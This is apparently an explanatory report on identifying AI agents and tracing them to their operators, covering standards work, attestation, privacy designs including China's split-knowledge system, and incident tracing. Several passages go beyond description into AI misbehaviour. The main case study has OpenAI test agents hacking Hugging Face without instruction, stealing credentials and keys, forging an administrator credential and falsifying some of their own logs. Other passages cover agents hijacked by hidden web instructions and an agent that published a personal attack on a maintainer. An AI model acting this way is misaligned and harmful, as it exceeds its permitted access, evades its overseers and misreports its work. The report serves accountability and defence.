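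| Bormann and colleagues' draft | Access tokens that work only with a particular key | Individual proposal |
| McGuinness's instance profile | A common format for naming agent instances | Individual proposal |
| AUDIT | Traceable records of delegation between agents | Exploratory session in November 2026 |

Web Bot Auth is the furthest along of the unfinished items. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page lists an active working group with an approved charter. The charter, dated October 2025, set an April 2026 deadline for sending finished specifications to the IETF's leadership for review. According to Rijo, the group adopted its main draft only on 1 September.

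Companies began signing requests without waiting for the standard. Google signs some of its agent's requests, but describes this as experimental and advises websites to keep checking network addresses by default. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta started signing a small share of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October. Amazon uses one signing key for its whole agent service and plans to add separate keys for customers.

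A signature with a company-wide key protects against ID spoofing but not against confusing two of that company's agents. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) makes a related complaint, that servers see the intermediary but not the user behind it. A "Hashed User ID" is a partial remedy. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), it lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. This is more precise than blocking every ChatGPT user, but it has the same limit as any user account. Rijo adds that a new coalition, whose members are unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF.

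Two IETF groups are working on the underlying questions. In a series of meetings in September and October 2026, the OAuth group discussed whether the standard's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). The WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) group deals with how running pieces of software identify themselves to each other. The groups held a joint session at IETF 127 (San Francisco, 14 to 20 November). Flanagan writes that they discussed how people have often been imprecise about whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. The OAuth group, whose standard many agents use, is therefore still discussing the distinction at the centre of the 2024 proposal.

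The same meeting included a "birds of a feather" session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). The IETF uses these sessions for an initial discussion of a topic. On 6 July, it had declined an earlier request for the session, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). The IETF agenda for November ruled out presentations of draft solutions and gave 30 of the 90 minutes to open discussion of what a future group should cover. In May, Thomas Fossati had commented in the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* that the proposal seemed to overlap considerably with the work of WIMSE, OAuth and others.

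### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves only that the signer had access to a particular private key. If a thief copies the key, the thief's signatures are just as valid as the owner's, and a capable agent might be able to copy a key by itself.

Even when the key is safe, the signature doesn't show which model is running. Suppose North's credential lists north-2 as the model behind a02, but North has quietly switched to a cheaper one. The software that signs the requests works as before, so every check at the airline still succeeds.

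The signature also can't reveal a hijacking. If a02 reads a web page with hidden instructions and then tries to buy forty tickets, the request comes from the real a02, with its real key and ID. None of the three attacks in the 2024 paper has taken place. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could scan an agent's interaction history for such instructions and add a certificate to its ID if it finds none. They note that this party would see the whole history, which is a serious privacy risk. The certificate would also go out of date quickly, because the next page the agent reads may contain an attack. A service therefore has good reason to keep its own spending limits, as Loosemore recommends, since they work whether or not anyone notices the hijacking.

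Finally, the claims attached to an ID may be wrong. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system card since the first release. They propose regular audits of these claims, which would require auditors who can inspect the deployer's systems from the inside.

### Can hardware show which model is running?

Hardware attestation could narrow the first of these gaps. Some manufacturers build a private key into their processors. When a program starts in a protected part of the machine, the processor computes a hash of the program and signs a report containing the hash. A remote checker can verify the manufacturer's signature and compare the hash with the expected one. The checker first sends a random number that the processor must include in the report, so that an old report can't be reused.

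An agent's ID could build on this by having the protected program generate a02's key pair and put the public key in the report. The airline would then know that the private key was created inside a machine running that exact program. If the hash also covered the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), North couldn't switch models without changing the hash.

The airline would still need North, or preferably an independent auditor, to publish which hash stands for north-2 and what tests that version passed. Large models run across many chips, so the attestation has to cover all of them and the connections between them. Researchers with physical access to machines have extracted attestation keys from some processors, which matters because the deployer, whose claim the airline wants to check, often controls the machine.

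Attestation does little against hijacking. Hidden instructions in a web page change the model's input but not the program or weights, so a02 produces the same hash whether or not it has been hijacked. Attestation may be most useful for agents that people run on rented computers, where no well-known deployer vouches for the claim about the model. Customers of a large deployer gain less from it, since that deployer already has a reputation and contracts to protect.

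### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

In fingerprinting, a checker tries to recognise a model or an agent without relying on its credentials. An *algorithmic fingerprint* comes from the model itself. For example, the checker can send test prompts and compare the answers with the claimed model's known answers. A developer can also train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, and later use that prompt to recognise it. A *behavioural fingerprint* comes from an agent's ordinary activity, such as its wording, its timing and the order in which it uses its tools.

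Test prompts could expose a deployer that substitutes a cheaper model, and they work without special hardware. But a deployer that recognises the test prompts can send those to the right model and everything else to the cheaper one. Test prompts also can't tell a02 from any other instance of north-2, because they all share the same weights. A behavioural fingerprint can be more specific because it also reflects the agent's instructions and its user's habits. But the fingerprint becomes unreliable when the user changes the task, and an attacker who has observed the agent long enough may be able to imitate its behaviour.

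Errors are a bigger problem at scale. Suppose an airline receives 100,000 agent requests a day, ten of them from impostors or hijacked agents. A behavioural test catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 1,010 requests, of which only nine or ten will be real cases. The airline could reasonably respond to a flag by asking the user to confirm the booking, but it shouldn't accuse anyone on the basis of a flag alone.

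One advantage of behavioural fingerprints over signatures and attestation is that they can show signs of a hijacking. Banks already use this approach when they query a card payment that doesn't fit the customer's habits, even though the card and PIN are correct. If a02 has spent an hour comparing economy fares and suddenly orders forty business-class seats, anyone who has seen its earlier requests can see the change. The airline may have seen only the final order, so North is usually in a better position to spot it.

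## Who should be able to find out who is behind an agent?

A signature can show an airline that a booking came from north-2:a02, but it doesn't show which person or company wanted the ticket. Somebody needs to be able to find that out, or the victim of a fraud has nobody to sue. But anyone who can do so can usually identify the users of harmless agents too, and learn a good deal about them. Estonia is already planning ID numbers for agents, so governments and companies have to decide who should hold the records that link agents to their users, and who may use them.

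Chan and colleagues (2025) give several reasons to link an agent to whoever is behind it. The link makes it harder for one person to pose as many, as when a fraudster took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating songs and setting up fake accounts to play them. It also makes strangers more willing to deal with an agent, much as identity checks on drivers reassure people who use ride-hailing apps.

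### What an agent's activity reveals

An identifier such as north-2:a02 contains no information about the user. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues describe two ways someone could still identify the user. Times and details in an incident report may be enough for an outsider to recognise the person. If the deployer keeps a database that links each ID to a user account, an attacker could steal the database or an overreaching government could demand it.

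Websites have tracked their visitors for decades, but agents can reveal more about their users. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline sites with knowing that they asked an agent for a flight that would accommodate a medical condition, cost less than a certain amount and get them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

Delegation tokens could add to the problem. If a02 shows the airline a token that allows it to spend up to 1,200 euros on a flight to Lisbon, the airline learns the most the user is prepared to pay. A proof that the fare is within the limit would serve the same purpose and reveal less.

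Even if an ID contains no history, services can record which IDs they have dealt with. Chan and colleagues compare this to tracking people across websites with cookies. An agent that runs for months would reveal a lot about its user's preferences. Advertisers could then try to get the agent to recommend their products, and political campaigns could try to influence the user's vote through it.

Services might also rank users by how likely their agents seem to be involved in fraud. A pattern that appears to predict fraud may only reflect some other factor, and honest users then lose access because they resemble a suspect group. Chan and colleagues give the example of toxic comment detectors, which can be biased against African American English. They add that such a ranking could be unjust even if the pattern did cause fraud.

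Criminals could use the records too. According to Chan and colleagues, a leaked log of agent activity would help attackers find valuable targets. It would also show which sites an agent visits often, so an attacker could hide instructions on one of them telling the agent to transfer money. Chan and colleagues also warn that losing anonymity could expose people to doxxing (the publication of private details such as a home address), discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas.

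Users could avoid all this by running agents without IDs. But Chan and colleagues expect that users may have no real choice if most agents come to trust only agents with IDs.

Chan and colleagues suggest protecting privacy by showing different information to different parties. A government authority might see the user's name, for example, while an airline sees only that the system prompt contains no attempt to disable the agent's safeguards. This works as long as recipients keep the information to themselves, and Chan and colleagues concede that it is hard to stop someone who has a name from passing it on. A deployer can also delete old records, but then later investigations can't use them.

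### Could IDs become a tool of mass control?

If a government required every agent to have an ID and issued one only after inspecting the agent's model, instructions and memory, its inspectors would see whatever people had told their assistants about their illnesses, travel plans and relationships. The government could also try to silence a critic by refusing or withdrawing the ID, and the critic might then be unable to bank or book a train through an agent. Transparency rules and court orders would help in some countries, but many people live in countries where courts don't reliably restrain the government.

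The 2024 proposal doesn't involve inspections of this kind. A deployer needs no one's approval to issue an ID, and services would still admit agents without one. But Chan and colleagues expect pressure to attach more information once IDs exist. A modest scheme could therefore become intrusive without anyone planning it. For instance, if a certain pattern of activity was associated with abuse, services would have a reason to start collecting data on it.

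A government could instead require detailed IDs only from agents that act for companies and public bodies. Personal agents could then show little more than a pseudonym, with the user's name available by court order. This would protect the people who have most to lose from surveillance. It would also give fraudsters a reason to present their agents as personal ones, so services would probably still want more information before a large payment.

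### A different identifier for each service

The design from the August 2026 workshop starts from a similar compromise. Hadfield and colleagues base it on *pairwise pseudonymous identifiers*, which tie an agent to a responsible person or company without revealing who that is. They don't explain "pairwise", but it usually means that each pair of parties has its own identifier. The airline might know an agent as p-418 and the hotel might know it as p-902, so the two companies can't match their records by comparing identifiers.

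To get such an identifier, an agent has to register with a third-party registry and name its principal. It can also register an *agent profile*, which has four standard parts:

- an "agent bill of materials", listing the underlying models, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent
- the identity of the principal
- the agent's authorisation, meaning what it may do and who approved that
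- other details that matter in a particular trade, such as a general description of what the agent is trying to achieve

A counterparty decides how much to check. A site that publishes timetables could ignore identity. A shop could confirm only that the identifier exists. A bank that receives an order for a large transfer could ask the registry about the agent's authorisation or its principal's identity. Hadfield and colleagues compare this with the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

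Sensitive parts of the record could go into a *data escrow*, where a neutral third party keeps them. The third party would disclose some or all of them only if the agent had caused harm and someone had gone through due process of law. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start building this from existing standards, without new legislation or a new government body.

The article is not entirely clear about who can find out who is behind an agent. It describes counterparties tracing an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", but also escrowed data that is released only through legal process. A shopkeeper with a complaint might learn who sent an agent by asking the registry under the first arrangement, but would have to go to court under the second.

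One of the original advantages of agent IDs was that they made it easier to connect complaints from different companies, and pairwise identifiers also weaken this advantage. If a faulty travel agent disrupts three sites, their complaints will contain three different identifiers, and only someone with the full list of the agent's identifiers can match them. The registry could do this, but only if it received the complaints and had permission to compare them.

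The registry also becomes a more attractive target for attackers. If services query it about each transaction, it accumulates a record of where every agent does business, and if it holds the principals' names too, a single break-in exposes both. Dividing the information between two organisations would reduce that risk.

### How China's system splits the link

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes a Chinese national system that divides the knowledge of who is behind an agent between two government bodies, a method it calls *split-knowledge binding*. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows who a person is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center, a public institution under the country's economic planning agency, knows which agents belong to the same person but not who that person is.

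A person joins as follows:

1. The person opens the State Information Center's app, which passes them to the ministry's identity service. The ministry checks who they are, partly with a face scan.
2. The ministry tells the Center that the person is real and sends it a *pairwise reference*. This number always stands for the same person in the ministry's dealings with the Center, but the ministry uses a different number for that person with every other organisation. It doesn't send the name.
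3. The person installs the Center's connector, a small program that runs on their own computer, phone or rented server, and links an agent to it. The agent has its own key pair. The Center records the public key and issues a credential confirming that the agent has a verified principal.
4. When the agent uses a service that demands accountability, it uses the credential to prove that it has a verified principal, without revealing who. The service checks the proof and keeps it.

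The identity check happens once per person, while step 3 happens for each new agent. Companies go through a business register instead of the ministry. A third body, the China Internet Network Information Center, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address. The center holds no information about who owns which agent.

Afterwards the records look roughly like this, with an invented reference number:

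```
Ministry of Public Security   reference 5521  ->  the person's name
State Information Center      agent's address  ->  reference 5521
The service                   agent's address, proof, time of the call
```

To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the Center to hand over the reference for that agent's address, and receives 5521. It then orders the ministry to identify the person behind 5521. Only the authority has both pieces of information. Neither body notifies the person or knows that anyone has been identified, because each has handed over only its own piece.

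Compared with one central database, this arrangement protects people from a thief or a corrupt employee at either body, who would get either names or agents, but not both. It also leaves two sets of paperwork. Services never hold a name from the ID system, so they can't sell or leak one.

Splitting a trace between two bodies doesn't protect anyone from the state as a whole. He and colleagues write that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both bodies, and that no technical control would block an improper request. Each body may keep a log of its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to check whether the traces were justified. The Center can also see all of one person's agents together. It could avoid this by using a new reference for each agent, but then cutting off all of a person's agents at once would be harder.

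He and colleagues summarize the case against their own system as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that joining is voluntary under present law, that businesses cannot find out who is behind an agent, and that neither body can identify anyone alone. However, a new law could make joining compulsory, and joining would be less voluntary in practice if important services started to demand the credential. They conclude that the design is defensible only where something credibly constrains the tracing authority, and they decline to judge whether anything does in China.

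They do propose safeguards against gradually extending the tracing power from serious crime to minor offences: an independent oversight body with real powers, permissions that expire unless renewed, and published statistics on the number of traces. The system they describe does not include any of these safeguards.

Someone cheated by an anonymous agent can find out who was responsible only by getting the authorities to start a trace. He and colleagues accept this drawback because dishonest companies could also use any method that let victims unmask a user. But the police may not pursue a loss of forty euros.

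The paper discloses that its authors have a stake in the system. The first author runs a company that helped build it and holds shares in the joint venture that operates it, and other authors work for the public bodies involved.

He and colleagues scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. Searches in early December 2026 found no report of a launch and no measurements from the system. The July paper has no measurements either, but it commits to publishing some later, including how often agents were misused and how often the authorities traced an agent. Some figures will be approximate or missing because they are government data. The paper also warns against treating a low number of traces as success, since it could equally mean that few people had joined.

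Other Chinese projects are easy to mistake for this one. 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), a local newspaper report, covers the September trial of an agent identity network in Xiamen, the second city after Beijing to host one. A different institute is behind that network. The roughly 2,000 identity codes in 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) belong to China's interconnection standard for agents.

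### Whom does the user have to trust?

He and colleagues compare their system, which they class as *state escrow*, with two alternatives.

In the first alternative, users hold their own credentials and decide what to show each time. The European Union's digital identity wallets work this way for people. Users don't have to rely on the state to keep their identities secret from businesses. But they can also choose to reveal nothing, so a victim may have no way to reach an unwilling user. An agent that makes thousands of decisions also can't stop to ask the user for consent each time, although the user could set rules in advance.

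Wallets don't remove the need to trust the issuer. According to He and colleagues, EU law forbids issuers to track, without permission, how people use their credentials, but the current technical formats don't prevent it. The issuer's signature on a credential stays the same every time the user shows it. If a service passes that signature back to the issuer, the issuer can recognise it and identify the user.

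The other alternative is a *cryptographic threshold*. Here the name is encrypted, and at least *k* out of *n* organisations have to cooperate to decrypt it. The underlying idea is simple when *k* is 2. Suppose the secret is the number 7. Someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and gives each organisation one point on it:

```
organisation A   (1, 10)
organisation B   (2, 13)
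organisation C   (3, 16)
```

Any two organisations can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One alone learns nothing, because a line through (1, 10) can cross the axis anywhere. For *k* = 3, a parabola replaces the line. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. They can also let the organisations decrypt one name at a time without ever assembling the whole key.

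Unlike China's arrangement, a threshold prevents fewer than *k* participants from quietly carrying out a trace, whatever the rules say or an official orders. He et al. concede that this is the best of the three at preventing abuse. They chose the split between two bodies because the ministry's existing service worked that way, and a threshold would have meant rebuilding the national identity system.

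They also argue that the state would in practice appoint all *n* organisations. If it did, it could compel *k* of them just as it can compel two agencies. The mathematics therefore helps most when some of the organisations are independent, for example a privacy regulator, a court and a body in another country. The drawback of independence is that even a lawful trace can fail. If a trace needs three of five organisations, it fails when three refuse or lose their keys.

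| Design | What the user has to trust | What can go wrong for a victim |
|---|---|---|
| User-held credentials | The issuer and the services not to compare records | The user refuses to reveal anything |
| State escrow | The courts and agencies to refuse improper traces | The authorities decline to start a trace |
| Cryptographic threshold | Fewer than *k* organisations to collude or give in to pressure | Too few organisations are available or willing |

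He and colleagues recommend choosing between escrow and user-held credentials by asking whether users have more reason to fear businesses or the state. If users have more to fear from businesses, escrow can hide their names from those businesses. If they have more to fear from the state, they should hold their own credentials. He and colleagues say nobody should set up escrow where courts can't restrain the state, even if businesses are the greater danger.

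This rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because users of the same system have different fears. A shopper may worry mostly about advertisers, and a journalist about the police. Agents also work across borders, and He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, splitting the market for agents' services between the two groups.

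### How much should a service record?

All three designs determine who can learn the user's name. How much services can learn without a name depends on how often agents have to identify themselves. He et al. use the term *accountability surface* for the set of an agent's actions that leave a verified record tied to its identity. A system's operators can make this surface larger or smaller.

Suppose an agent spends twenty minutes on a recruitment site, making 15 calls, such as searches and applications, and exchanging 60 messages with the site's own agent. If the agent identifies itself once per session, the site has one verified record, which shows when the agent connected. If the agent provides proof of identity with each call, the site has 15 records and can show that this agent submitted a particular application. If the agent signs each message, the site has 60 signed messages and can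 also show what the agent promised in a negotiation.

More detailed records are better evidence, but they also make the agent easier to follow, because each one adds a time and an action to the history attached to its identifier. A single connection at ten past one could be almost anybody's, but fifteen searches for nursing jobs in Porto, all made during a lunch break, greatly narrow down who could be behind the agent.

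In China's system, each call must include a proof only if the service requires accountability. Other services may accept calls without one. This seems a sensible default, since a record of who read a timetable, for example, would help very few victims. But it matters a great deal which services require proof, and a service has little reason not to demand it when doing so is no burden.

### What a site, two sites and the registry each learn

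A person might have two agents. Agent J looks for jobs on a recruitment site and compares prices for a diabetes drug on a pharmacy site. Agent K manages the person's savings. Neither site needs the person's name for Agent J's tasks, and each records every call Agent J makes.

| Who is looking | J shows every site the same identifier | J shows each site a different identifier |
|---|---|---|
| The recruitment site alone | Everything J has done on that site | The same |
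| Both sites together | The agent looking for a job is also pricing a diabetes drug | Two histories with no identifier in common |
| The registry | J and K belong to the same person | The same, and perhaps which sites J uses |

The middle column describes China's system, where an agent's address is public and stays the same everywhere. Its pairwise references are between the ministry and the State Information Center, and services never see them. He et al. acknowledge that services can combine their records on one agent, and describe this as the tradeoff for giving agents a lasting address. The right-hand column is closer to the workshop's design.

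The difference becomes serious when J uploads a CV, because the recruitment site then gets a name from the document that it didn't get from the ID. If J uses one identifier everywhere, the two sites can combine their data to link that name to the pharmacy's records, and an employer who bought the data could reject the applicant for having diabetes. With pairwise identifiers, the sites would need another way to match the records, such as a shared network address or visits that always happen within the same minute.

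In both cases, sites can't link agent K to J. In China's system, this is because the proofs don't include the Center's identifier for the person. But any site can link an agent to its sub-agents if they share a connector, because they then sign with the same key.

The State Information Center can tell from its registry that J and K have the same principal, but it can't see their job searches, because the services keep the call records. To connect a named person to all of their agents' searches, an investigator would need the name from the ministry, the list of agents from the Center and the call records from each site. Most of the protection in this example comes from keeping those records apart, and it would disappear if the services had to send copies of their records to the registry.

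## Can an ID lead from an incident to a responsible party?

Someone harmed by an agent usually wants compensation, or at least an assurance that it won't happen again, and needs a person or company to get it from. Finding one requires evidence of which agent took the harmful action and evidence of who is responsible for that agent. Either can be missing. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face could see in detail what an attacker had done to its servers, but not whose agents had done it. In February, a software maintainer knew which agent had published a personal attack, but not who ran it.

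### What a victim needs in court

In the Lisbon example, the agent a04 mistakenly books forty hotel rooms. To recover its losses, the hotel first needs proof that a04 made the booking, such as a signed request. It then needs a record that connects a04 to its principal. North's customer database might hold that record, or two government bodies might each hold half of it, as in China's split-knowledge binding.

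He and colleagues argue that only a path from action to agent to principal has legal force. They consider three other ways to hold agents accountable and find each useful but insufficient. With monitoring, the hotel could watch every step an anonymous agent takes and still have nobody to sue. A public record of bad behaviour would warn other hotels about a04 but wouldn't compensate the first one. Spending limits and similar controls prevent many harms but not all, and victims take the remaining ones to court.

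By their definition, the path must work whenever someone lawfully invokes it, require due process so that not just anybody can use it at any time, and end at a definite person rather than a probable match. A behavioural fingerprint doesn't meet the last requirement, because most of the agents it flags may be innocent.

"Only" is a little strong. Banks in the UK have to refund many victims of payment fraud even if nobody finds the fraudster, and courts in some countries can order a web host to remove a page whose author is unknown. But these remedies only move the loss to somebody else or limit the damage, and leave whoever caused the harm free to do it again. He and colleagues also limit their claim to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract, and don't suggest that attribution should replace monitoring or prevention.

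### Tracing a scam call

Chan and colleagues describe how a trace might work for telephone scams:

1. A user starts an agent and tells it to make scam calls.
2. The agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps at different deployers, and each begins calling people through a telephone company.
3. Each sub-agent gives the telephone company its ID, which names its deployer and links to the agent that started it.
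4. The telephone company connects the calls and stores the ID in its record of each call.
5. Some of the victims complain to the telephone company, which informs the police.
6. The police look up the calls and contact the deployers, with a warrant if they need one to see the logs.
7. The police and the deployers follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent and its user.

Steps 3 and 4 provide the link from action to agent, and steps 6 and 7 the link from agent to user.

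Even without IDs, the police could ask internet providers who was using the sub-agents' IP addresses, if the telephone company had recorded those addresses. Chan and colleagues concede that, on a conservative view, IDs would only speed up a trace that was already possible in this case.

The time an ID saves could matter more than this suggests. An agent that runs on a deployer's servers connects to the internet from them, so its IP address leads the police to the deployer rather than the user. The deployer then has to search its logs for a session that called a certain number at a certain time. If the deployer deletes logs after 30 days and finding the right deployer and session would take six weeks, the session's logs will be gone before anyone finds them. An ID that names both might have led the police to those logs in two days.

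IDs could also show that many small complaints involve the same operation. The police may not investigate a loss of forty euros, but they might investigate an operation that took forty euros from each of 3,000 people. If the scammer opened accounts under different names at three deployers, IP addresses alone might suggest three unrelated callers, but the links to a common ancestor would show that the calls came from one operation.

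But all of this depends on step 3. A scammer can run the agents at home or choose a deployer that doesn't issue IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone company could refuse to connect agents without an ID. This would block some scammers, but it would also give the rest a reason to obtain someone else's ID.

### When the trail ends at the wrong person

A scammer could pay a student 200 euros to register the agents. The police could then easily follow both links to a real person with a verified name, but that person would know very little about the scam. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem of *straw principals* and note that the person identified is not necessarily the one responsible. The trace still has some value because the student may be able to say who paid, but the police would have to find the scammer through an ordinary investigation.

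People might also lend their IDs to friends or customers. Chan and colleagues think users may hesitate to do this, because the borrower could permanently damage the ID's reputation. That risk should deter someone whose assistant has built up a good record over several years, but it won't deter someone who registers an ID to sell it. The owner can also keep the ID and pass on what they obtain with it, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. Chan and colleagues see no easy way to track or prevent this.

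A copied ID creates a worse problem, because it leads to someone who had no part in the incident. Even if thieves have copied only one ID in a thousand, a much larger share of scam calls could lead to innocent people, because scammers have far more reason than others to use a stolen ID. If they use one for half of their calls, half of all scam calls will lead to an innocent person.

Chan and colleagues suggest that everyone who can see an ID should also be able to see when someone has compromised it, but this helps only after someone notices the theft. An investigator can detect an unnoticed theft by comparing records from both ends. If the telephone company has a call from a02 at 14:05 and North's logs show that a02 was idle, someone else probably used the ID. The comparison fails if an attacker hijacked a02 itself with hidden instructions, because the two records then match. In that case,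 the investigator would have to examine what a02 had read.

### Who attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible until about a week after the attack ended.

| July 2026 | What happened |
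|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without naming a culprit |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
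| 21 | OpenAI goes public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to help reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company could tell that an autonomous system of agents carried it out, but not which model the agents ran on or who was behind them. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

The connection came from matching credentials (here, the access tokens and keys that let software into an account). According to OpenAI's August report on the incident, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of an OpenAI server.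 Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI had asked for the credentials to be revoked.

This method worked because the company responsible was investigating its own systems and contacted the victim, neither of which a criminal group would have done. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI on its own, but a name in an attacker's traffic is weak evidence, because attackers often route their traffic through other victims' machines. These agents did too, relaying requests through a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running there. The outside account that helped connect the two investigations belonged to someone else, whose credential had leaked online.

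It is easy to be wrong about who was involved in such a case. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its attribution to third parties on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI came forward.

OpenAI's report doesn't give the total number of agents. The usual figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Two of the investigators were staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the same numbers. Hugging Face's first disclosure gives a count of the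 attacker's actions but not of its agents, as one would expect from a victim that sees only the requests reaching its servers.

### What would IDs have changed?

Agent IDs would probably have changed very little in the Hugging Face incident. The agents got in partly by using other people's credentials, including those of 14 Hugging Face users, which one agent had found in a public dataset. They had no reason to present an ID of their own. Their first requests would have looked to Hugging Face like ordinary user activity, and anyone who treated the account names as proof of responsibility would have accused people who had done nothing worse than leave a credential exposed.

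Hugging Face could have demanded an ID from every agent, but people commonly use the platform through scripts and other simple programs, and an agent can pretend to be one. The key-bound access tokens in the draft by Bormann and colleagues might have been more useful, since the tokens in the public dataset would then have been useless to the agents. But this would not have identified anybody, and it would have blocked only one way in, since the agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software.

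Better identification looks more promising inside OpenAI. Until early July, many of its research workloads shared a credential for an internal service that supplies software packages, and agents were misusing that service to exchange messages. Staff couldn't tell from the shared credential which run had sent a request. A separate credential for each run would have let them trace a suspicious request directly to the agent that made it.

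The timing complicates this argument, because OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after an earlier security incident and several days before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't report giving each workload its own credential instead. According to its report, agents obtained anonymous access tokens for the service on 9 July, then stole a signing key and forged an administrator's credential on 13 July. Separate credentials would have helped investigators only until the agents could forge them.

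After an alert on 27 June, OpenAI staff had also already traced suspicious network activity to the same set of hacking tests, but the people on call advised that the tests didn't need to stop. They may not have known which agent was responsible, but they knew which tests to stop, so a more precise identifier wouldn't obviously have changed their decision.

IDs would have been most useful in the investigation afterwards. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents thought and did. The agents signed their messages with names they made up. One called itself PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task picked a similar name with a suffix to tell the two apart. To check how many of the relevant agents the transcripts covered, the investigators took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for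 the point where an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

If OpenAI's software had attached an identifier to every message, this search would have been a simple lookup. As in the scam-call scenario, the identifier would mostly save time, but it could save a lot. The investigators needed six days at OpenAI and roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits for the whole investigation, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they considered unreliable.

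The researchers found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A correct identifier would still lead an investigator to the right agent, but a falsified log would misrepresent what the agent did, so the log needs to be stored where the agent can't reach it.

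The other finding is that a lineage record would have missed the links between these agents. OpenAI's test software had started them separately, so the record would have shown hundreds of unrelated agents. But one agent handed out hundreds of assignments through the message board, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had taken on work that came from it directly or through others. Chan and colleagues' rules for identifiers are meant to lead investigators to whatever influenced an agent, which here would have required a record of messages as well as of parents and children. Tracing that influence made no difference to whom to sue, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI, but it would have mattered greatly if they had belonged to 700 different people.

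### What has OpenAI changed since?

Most of the changes OpenAI lists concern containment and monitoring. It is restricting the research systems' access to the internet. It has extended the monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI would have known before the attack whose agents were involved.

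OpenAI is also building tools to find and stop tests by type of workload, type of agent or task. These would let staff stop every run of a dangerous test at once, which is probably what they needed in July. But the tools sort agents by type. OpenAI doesn't list a separate identifier for each agent, or any way for outsiders to recognise an escaped OpenAI agent, so the next victim would still depend on OpenAI to notice and get in touch.

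### An agent with a name and no known operator

The February case failed at the other link. Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it because the project wants a human who understands each change to be involved. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing the maintainer of gatekeeping and prejudice.

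The agent had published the post under its own name, so nobody had to work out which agent was responsible. But it ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers, so there was no deployer with a customer database to check. The agent's accounts didn't show who had set it up either.

Later that month the operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh therefore got an explanation but did not learn whom he could name in a legal claim.

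An instance identifier would have added almost nothing here, because the agent already had a recognisable name. The agent lacked identity binding. For users who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, but doesn't check who the applicant is. An agent ID issued the same way would have let Shambaugh confirm that two posts came from the same agent, but the operator would have remained just as anonymous.

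GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, could require someone to verify the operator of every agent and keep the name in escrow. A court could then order the name released if Shambaugh had a good legal claim. The rule would also apply to everyone who uses an agent to fix a typo in a free program, and many of them have reasonable objections to handing over a passport. It is debatable whether one offensive blog post justifies this requirement, but the case is stronger for agents that can move money or place thousands of calls.

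### Does identifying someone settle who is at fault?

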